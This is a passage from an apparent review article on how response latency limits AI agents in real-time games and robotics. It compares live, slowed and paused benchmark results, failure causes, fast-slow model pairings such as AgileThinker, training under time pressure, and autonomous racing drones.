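Tang and colleagues also ran six of their models with paused and token clocks. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks with the clock paused, 30% with a token clock set at 64 tokens per second, and about 13% live. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 25%.

They then varied the token rate at low reasoning effort, which simulates faster or slower writing. The live column is an average of three runs:

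| Model | Live | 32 tokens/s | 64 tokens/s | 128 tokens/s | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 26% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 15% | 8% | 22% | 18% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13% | 4% | 2% | 18% | 22% |

The last two are streaming models, built to respond quickly to continuous input. They compared well with the others in live play, but all four standard models beat them at 64 tokens per second. Their live results therefore seem to depend a good deal on how fast they are served.

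For the standard models, the largest gains often came from the switch to the token clock itself. At 64 tokens per second, about the speed of an ordinary service, Opus, Gemini and Sol recovered more than half of the difference between their live and paused scores. The token clock counts writing time but not the wait for the first token. That wait probably explains much of the three models' poor live performance, although some of the services may also have generated text more slowly than 64 tokens per second. Kimi K3 instead gained most when the rate rose from 64 to 128 tokens per second.

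More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused. With the token clock, it raised Kimi's score from 24% to 36% but lowered Opus's from 44% to 30%. In live play, it lowered Sol's score from 18% to 11%. Whether extra reasoning is worth the delay depends on how much it improves the decision and how soon the opportunity disappears.

### How attempts fail

Tang and colleagues had Astra review the failed live attempts and assign one main cause to each. It labelled 2,326 failures and left 227 unlabelled for lack of clear evidence. Three of the causes concern timing:

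| Cause | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning for too long | 19.0% |
| Acting when it should wait, or waiting when it should act | 13.0% |
| Missing a change on the screen | 9.0% |
| Running out of time or steps, or stopping early | 20.6% |
| Carrying out a mouse or keyboard action wrongly | 15.8% |
| Misreading the task or picture, or faulty logic | 22.6% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time in Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Its reasoning included the ten-second limit for the move, but it kept rechecking the coordinates and wrote 1,501 tokens in 12.5 seconds.

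GPT-5.6 Sol correctly closed bookings for two cancelled cruises, but an order update later reopened one of them. The model missed the change even though it received a screen showing 14 free places. It waited ten seconds and moved on, so customers could still book a cancelled trip. In a driving game, Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear road to its right, but chose to wait for a second and crashed.

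The quickest models made different mistakes from the others. Reasoning too long caused only 0.7% of failures for Jev and two other models that don't let users adjust reasoning effort. Acting or waiting at the wrong moment caused 26.1%, about twice the share for the other models.

These labels probably understate the effect of slowness. Two of them, reasoning for too long and not finishing, account for about 40% of the failures. But with the clock paused, Opus at high effort avoided about two-thirds of its failures. A model that steers the wrong way may have chosen well for a picture that was four seconds old, and a reviewer who has to pick a single cause could easily call that poor judgement. Comparing the same model with the clock running and paused gives better evidence of how much slowness matters.

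### How a slowed game differs from a faster model

Slowing a game 64 times also makes everything between the model and the game 64 times faster in game time. In Gym-Anything-RT, sending an action and getting the next screenshot takes about 45 ms. For a response that normally takes ten seconds, the two cases compare as follows:

Game slowed 64 times: (10 seconds + 0.045 seconds) ÷ 64 = 0.16 seconds of game time

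Model 64 times faster: 10 seconds ÷ 64 + 0.045 seconds = 0.20 seconds

This difference is small, but "64 times faster" here refers to the whole response, and faster writing shortens only part of it. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast service, whole tasks finished only 5.6 times faster. That figure lies between the slowdowns of 4 and 16 in Astra's results. If the score rises evenly with each doubling, a 5.6-fold speed-up would bring Astra to about 25%. This is a rough guess, because the speed-up was measured on a different model doing different work.

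The time limits also affect the comparison. At a slowdown of 16, Astra had one hour per attempt, which allows less than four minutes of game time. At a slowdown of 64, it had six hours, which allows more than five and a half minutes. Some attempts at a slowdown of 16 may have failed only because they ran out of time.

Pausing a game gives the model more pictures as well as more time. In live and slowed games, the model gets one screenshot after each response. In paused games, it gets three to six, taken over 80 to 800 ms, so it can see which way things are moving. The extra pictures may explain part of the rise in score from 57% at the slowest speed to 75% when paused. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest another reason, that some tasks stay hard as long as anything keeps moving. But Astra, playing with single screenshots, scored only 66% on the twins, which don't require quick responses. Luna also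 did better on the twins when they paused, mainly on those that involve tracking changes over time. Both results suggest that the extra pictures help.

Realtime-Bench limits even an infinitely fast model, because agents receive one picture a second and may take at most one action per picture. That action can hold a key down or press it repeatedly, but agents could never match the people's average of one action every 0.87 seconds. An event at a random moment is also half a second old, on average, when it appears in a picture. Tang and colleagues shrink each picture to about a sixth of its original pixels to save processing time, which could remove some detail.

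### What faster hardware would settle

Neither Aggarwal and Welleck nor Tang and colleagues report results from the fastest services of 2026, which generate 750 to several thousand tokens a second. The closest evidence comes from simulations and one fast service.

Zhao and colleagues simulated writing speeds of 10 to 200 tokens a second in the 80 games that keep moving when the player is idle. The simulation counted only writing time, with no network delay. Limited to one action per response, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 39% at 200 tokens a second, about four times the ordinary speed. That was still well below its 58% with the clock paused.

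Pan and colleagues tested a real service, the Ultra Speed version of Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6. It took 1.6 seconds per response, more than six times as long as a human reaction, and averaged 6 points out of 100. That was better than GPT-6.1 Sol's 1.5 but less than half of Jev's score.

The most useful rerun would test one model on Gym-Anything-RT using both ordinary and very fast hardware, each located close to the game, with the same screenshots in both cases. If the model on fast hardware scored about as well in live play as it does on ordinary hardware in a game slowed by the same factor, slowed games would reliably predict the effect of future hardware. A lower score would suggest delays in the interface. The rerun would also show whether extra reasoning starts to help in live play, as it did when the game was slowed by a factor of 64.

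The researchers would also have to give the live model several pictures at a time to explain the gap between the slowed and paused scores. Realtime-Bench would need more than one picture a second to detect any speed-up beyond that rate.

Faster hardware would fix some failures but not others. At 750 tokens a second, Gemini's 1,501 tokens of Gomoku reasoning would take about two seconds, well within the ten-second limit. Faster hardware would not fix Astra's crash, because Astra had detected the gap 1.3 seconds ahead and chose to wait.

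## Preparing fast responses in advance

Engineers usually deal with slow models by having a slow process plan while a fast one keeps acting on the latest plan. The scripts that Astra wrote for itself in Aggarwal and Welleck's games worked this way. Some robots carry a small, fast model and consult a larger, slower one in a data centre, according to *When to Plan* (2026). *The Latent Bridge* (2026) pairs two models for video games, with the fast one acting about 15 times a second and the slow one deliberating about once a second. In one human reaction time, the fast model therefore acts nearly four times and the slow one completes about a quarter of a round of deliberation.

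### One control loop, tick by tick

A robot arm may need a new movement command every 20 ms. Large models take longer than that to respond. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that one robot model takes 76 ms to produce a plan on a powerful graphics card, not counting network delays. The model therefore plans a series of movements at once, and the arm carries them out while the model prepares the next series.

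Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of an arm moving past an obstacle. Its current plan, A, goes over the top. Just after tick 3 the model receives a new picture and starts on plan B, which takes seven ticks, or 140 ms:

| Tick | Model | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About to receive a new picture | Follows plan A, over the obstacle |
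| 4 to 10 | Works out plan B | Still follows plan A |
| 11 | Delivers plan B, under the obstacle | Has to change plans partway |

Plan B arrives too late to use its first seven movements, which were meant for ticks 4 to 10. The eighth was planned for an arm already heading under the obstacle, but the arm is heading over it, so a direct switch would jerk the arm violently. Averaging the two plans is no safer, because the path halfway between them may run straight into the obstacle.

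Black and colleagues have the model treat the movements for ticks 4 to 10 as fixed and fill in the rest of plan B so that it continues smoothly from them. With this method, a robot could light a match despite delays of more than 300 ms. It also made the same movements 20% faster than when it stopped to wait for each plan.

If plan A runs out before plan B arrives, the arm has nothing to do, a condition that *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) calls starvation. Engineers avoid it by requesting plans early. In *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026), each plan contains 48 movements covering 0.8 seconds, and the robot requests the next plan after 24 movements, leaving 0.4 seconds for it to arrive. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) explains that the right margin is hard to choose because the delay varies with network traffic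 and the load on the chips.

Smooth movement doesn't mean a quick response to surprises. Suppose the obstacle moves at the start of tick 4, just after the camera has taken its picture. Plan B is then already out of date. The next picture, taken after tick 10, shows the change, but the plan based on it takes effect only at tick 18:

14 ticks × 20 ms = 280 ms

The arm receives 50 commands a second, but it can take longer than a person to react to something new. *FASTER* (2026) identifies this lag between what a robot sees and what it does as a drawback of planning and acting at the same time.

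### Reading a plan before it is finished

AgileThinker, a design from November 2025, shortens the wait by letting the fast model read the slow model's reasoning as it is written. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, the fast model was DeepSeek V3, which answers directly, and the slow model was DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length first. They played Freeway (crossing lanes of traffic), Snake, and the cooking game Overcooked (with a scripted partner). Game time was measured in generated tokens, and the games advanced whether or not the player had chosen an action.

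R1 reasons throughout each step and continues into the next one if necessary. If a step lasts 8,000 tokens and 2,000 of them are reserved for V3, the fast model, V3 starts after 6,000. It reads the current state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses an action before the step ends. The best reserve was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. A smaller reserve cut V3 off too soon, while a larger one made it start too early and miss some of R1's reasoning.

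These are average scores for the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result any player achieved:

| Tokens per step | V3 alone | R1 alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

R1's score collapsed because it carried out plans for situations that had already passed. V3 always answered in time but looked only a short way ahead. In one game of Snake, V3 went for the nearest food and trapped itself, while R1 hit a wall because the snake had moved while R1 was reasoning. AgileThinker avoided both mistakes.

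A single model sometimes did better than the pair. In Snake, R1 alone scored 0.96 to the pair's 0.83 at 32,000 tokens per step, and V3 alone scored 0.48 to the pair's 0.42 at 4,000. In another test, which used the newer DeepSeek V3.2 for both roles at the hardest level, the fast mode alone averaged 0.42 at 4,000 tokens and the pair 0.39, but the pair led by 0.55 to 0.42 at 8,000. A slow model helps little if it doesn't get far enough to find anything useful.

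The pair also writes more text than either model alone, but this accounts for little of its advantage. When the two models had to take turns within the same total number of tokens, their average at 8,000 tokens per step fell only from 0.77 to 0.72.

These steps were very long by human standards. At the speed of DeepSeek's own service, 8,000 tokens took about six minutes, or 1,440 human reaction times. AgileThinker still won all three games when the researchers ran them by a real clock at that pace. Fitting even the shortest setting into one human reaction time would require a much faster service:

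4,000 tokens ÷ 0.25 seconds = 16,000 tokens per second

That is nearly four times the speed Cerebras reports for a much smaller model on the CS-4.

### Following a stored plan while another model checks it

A fast process can also follow a stored plan without rereading the planner's reasoning at every step. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a simulated agent that rescues valuable objects from fire, flood and wind. A language model lists the objects in the order the agent should fetch them, and the agent works through the list. A formula measures how much the scene has changed since the model made the list, and the model makes a new list if the change is large enough. Meanwhile, a second model checks whether the current action still makes sense and interrupts only if it doesn't.

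The system saved 44% of the objects' value, compared with 25% for the best ordinary language-model agent. It took 25 actions per attempt, while the ordinary agent took 11. The stored plan accounted for most of the improvement in value saved, since the system still saved 40% without the second model. Training the ordinary agent's model, GPT-3.5, on 1,000 examples produced by GPT-5 raised its score from 25% to 35%. The reported delay of 0.38 seconds per decision includes only the time the agent spends waiting, not the second model's work in the background.

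### Thinking between games

The slow model doesn't have to run during play. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, which was too slow for live games, to teach Jev, a much faster decision model.

After each set of games, Sol studies recordings of Jev's failures. It then returns to saved moments in paused or slowed copies of the games, tries other moves and writes short rules based on what works. One rule for the platform game Mario is to release the jump button before starting another jump. Jev tests draft rules at live speed, and Sol revises them. A new set of rules replaces the old one only if it raises Jev's score on separate games.

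Two rounds of teaching raised Jev's live score from 13.5 to 24.2 out of 100, with gains in all six types of game. After one round, the score reached 19.4 when both models practised, but stayed at about 13 when Sol wrote rules from the recordings alone or when only Jev had tried the rules out. The amount of practice differed between these tests, so they don't show exactly how much each part contributed.

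The whole process cost about $24 in model fees, and Jev needed no help from Sol once play began. Jev benefited from an earlier search, as a chess network does when it is trained on an engine's evaluations. Most of the rules also helped other models, although one larger model got worse at Tetris and at an obstacle-running game. Pan and colleagues did not test the rules on unfamiliar types of game. Even after the lessons, Jev scored far below the 44 that Sol averages when the games pause for it.

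### Training under a running clock

People chose the division of labour in advance for both the pair and the teacher. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 2026) instead trained one small model, with four billion parameters, to decide for itself when to stop reasoning and act. The model learned this by trial and error in Snake and in Frogger, a game about crossing a road.

The method has three parts. The game keeps moving during training, so delays hurt the model's play. Updates on the game are added to the model's text while it is still reasoning, so it can revise its plan before acting. The game also starts slowly, with 1,600 tokens between updates, and gradually speeds up. This gradual speedup mattered most at high speed. In familiar Snake tasks with 50 tokens between updates, it raised the score from 0.60 to 0.85.

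The trained model then played a version of Frogger that it had not practised, in which the frog has to cross the road and return. These are the shares of games won:

| Tokens between updates | Trained in paused games | Trained with a fixed token limit per action | Trained with all three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49% | 97% | 95% |
| 200 | 8% | 28% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27% | 88% |
| 50 | 0% | 24% | 69% |

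At 50 tokens, the model trained in paused games lost every time because a car hit it before it acted. The model with a fixed limit always acted in time but chose a fatal move in 76% of games. The third model lost 19% of games through delay and 12% through bad moves.

AgileThinker earned 18% of the available reward on the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 83% for the new method. But this version of AgileThinker used the same small model, trained in paused games, so the result doesn't show that the original DeepSeek pair would have scored lower than the new method.

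A service that generates 200 tokens a second produces 50 tokens in a human reaction time of 250 milliseconds, not counting the wait for the first token. Models already run at several times that speed. Some useful reasoning should fit between one moment and the next in a simple game, if the model has been trained under that time pressure.

### Machines that do not deliberate

The fastest systems do no deliberate reasoning when they act. In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone's controller, a network with three layers of 64 neurons that sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. The network learned to fly in simulation and doesn't search for a route during the race.

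The drone takes longer than the 2 ms between commands to react to anything new, because it must first take and process a picture. At its top speed of 100 km/h, it covers about seven metres in one human reaction time.

The organisers allowed the AI teams' drones one camera and a motion sensor, with no outside tracking system. The course was two laps through 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. The drone's best time was 16.56 seconds, and the human pilots who finished their heats took between 19 and 24 seconds. But the official results list no finishing time for any of its three opponents, or for the drone in the final, so staying in the air probably mattered as much as speed.

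Autonomous racing drones had improved rapidly. In 2016, in the first of an earlier series of contests, they reached only 0.6 metres a second. In 2019 a winning drone averaged 6.8 metres a second, but human pilots were still faster. In 2022 a drone called Swift was the first to beat champion-level pilots, but its training used measurements from a motion-tracking system.

In automated trading on the Eurex exchange, the fastest orders follow the market data that prompted them by a measured 2.8 microseconds. A large model is far too slow to respond in that time, so people or slower programs have to decide in advance which messages should trigger which orders. Speed is also easier here because the messages have a standard format, the computers are close to the exchange and there are few possible replies. This is an extreme case of the trade-off Gwern describes, in which speed makes up for a lack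 of intelligence.

### Outside the prepared situations

Preparation can cover a range of conditions. Bahnam and colleagues varied the simulated drone's properties during training, many of them by 40% or 50%. In the fastest real lap, some measured forces differed from the standard model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable.

The Delft drone's training had not prepared it for other drones in its path. In a race between four autonomous drones at the same event, it flew more than twice as fast as the slowest, but it had no means of avoiding collisions and came third. The same system had beaten champions in one-on-one heats. Running the system faster would not have helped it avoid the other drones.

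A different racing drone had trouble when its surroundings changed. In *On Your Own* (2025), it lapped 1.27% faster on average than a human champion in an arena with measuring equipment, but was 3.65% slower than the fastest human in an arena without that equipment. The crashes in their races showed that the drone was consistent "even to a fault", while the human adapted better.

Speed also gives people less chance to correct a mistake. Pan and colleagues warn that a fast model may follow a harmful instruction repeatedly before anyone intervenes. A controller like the Delft drone's sends 125 commands in the quarter-second a person takes to begin responding.

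One partial remedy is to let the system choose when to think for longer. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a small network to decide how long a planner should work while the game continues. The network did better than fixed planning times in real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris, Snake, Hex and Go. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) combines a fast trained controller with a small language model that plans ahead, because such controllers perform worse outside the conditions they were trained in. Both systems still have to detect that a situation needs more thought while there is time left for it. A drone flying at 100 km/h that detects a hovering drone seven metres ahead has a quarter of a second to avoid it.
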